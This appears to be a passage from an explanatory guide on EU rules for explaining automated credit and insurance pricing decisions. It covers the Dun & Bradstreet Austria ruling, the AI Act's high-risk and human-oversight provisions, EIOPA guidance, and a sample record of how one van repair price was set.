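A price may still fall under these rules even if a manager approves it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. If an insurer's managers usually copied the recommended premium, as the hotel managers did with room prices, the insurer might struggle to show that a person had made the decision.

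*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on February 27, 2025, set out what a meaningful explanation is. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court handling the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

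An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose her data, its formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The agency had to explain which of her data it had used and how, even if the calculation was complicated.

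The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, a firm could write, "We used your payment history, your income and the length of time at your address. We refused the contract because of two missed payments last year. If you had missed no payments, we would have accepted you." A chart of SHAP values would be riskier, because it does not show how different data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is clear but not faithful to the model.

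Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, explains that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

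A firm that uses a vendor to set its prices therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide this information. The firm may be honest in telling a manager that the vendor won't disclose it, but an authority is unlikely to accept that answer.

### Credit and insurance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The two categories most relevant to pricing are systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list, though Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, points out that many guides wrongly treat all insurance pricing as high-risk.

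The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk system that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and may add expenses and a profit margin to reach the premium. The van price has the same structure, but a van repair contract is neither life nor health insurance. *Essential Services* also describes a system that helps design life insurance products, which is outside this high-risk category if the insurer does not use it to assess or price individual cases. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on May 19, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

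One of the Act's rules directly concerns what a manager can understand. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
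- override its output or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

A manager at a health insurer who sees only the final premium could do very little of the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. She would need at least the forecast behind the premium, a warning when that forecast rests on few cases, and a way to change the price. Article 14 does not prescribe an explanation method. An insurer that has tested whether its managers notice planted errors would have better evidence that they can oversee the system than one that has only bought explanation software.

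The European Commission's *Article 86* gives customers a separate right. If a company bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

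AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, argues that this right may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent one. But the GDPR right covers only decisions made by software alone, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. Article 86 could therefore help a borrower refused by a loan officer who looked at a score and exercised real judgment.

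The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and life and health insurance, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. Article 26 will require companies using these systems to tell people about them and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

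Article 86 is not on the list of postponed rules, so it has applied since August 2, 2026, under the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Customers probably cannot use the right before then, though a court could disagree.

Private companies' systems already in use on that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An insurer that plans to refit its model with new inputs should first find out whether the refit would end the exemption.

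Car and home insurers have other guidance. On August 6, 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, which covers AI systems in insurance that are neither banned nor high-risk. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* notes that the opinion adds no new requirements. Like the US bank guidance on effective challenge, the opinion concerns a company's own controls and gives customers no new right to an explanation.

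EIOPA's opinion is still useful to a pricing manager. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*, supervisors should expect insurers to document their AI, from data collection and the choice of algorithm to the reasons for decisions. Burning Cost recommends the opinion's documentation template to pricing teams, calling it the closest any regulator has come to a worked example.

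### A record of each price

One short record can support most of these explanations if the software saves it when producing the quote. In this example, the manager has learned that a garage recently replaced the van's troublesome part.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and decision-maker | March 3, 2026; van contracts manager |
| Inputs and their sources | Eight years old and 130,000 miles, from the customer's form; $290 last year, from the firm's records |
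| Model version | Repair model 4, in use since January 2026 |
| Forecast | 12%, or $240, based on 450 similar vans |
| Optimizer's proposal | $330 |
| Binding rule | 10% limit on increases, which lowered the price to $319 |
| Override | $310 |
| Reason and evidence | Garage replaced the part in February; invoice attached |
| Explanation sent to the customer | "We lowered your price because of the new part." |

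The firm should keep a working copy of each old version of the model, along with the optimizer settings and pricing rules used with it. An analyst can then rerun a disputed quote months later and find out what would have changed it. The final price and a list of SHAP values are not enough to do this.

The override entry matters because once a manager changes the price, the model's reasons no longer explain it. If the manager had instead raised the price on a hunch, an explanation based on age and mileage would be false, even if it described the forecast accurately.

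Managers should write their reasons as facts they would be willing to show the customer, such as "Invoice shows a new gearbox." In the EU, people can request the personal data a firm holds about them, which can include notes. A note such as "Older customer, won't shop around" could become evidence against the firm.

The right retention period varies by firm. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The firm should set a period for each kind of price and delete the records when that period ends, unless a complaint or lawsuit is still open.
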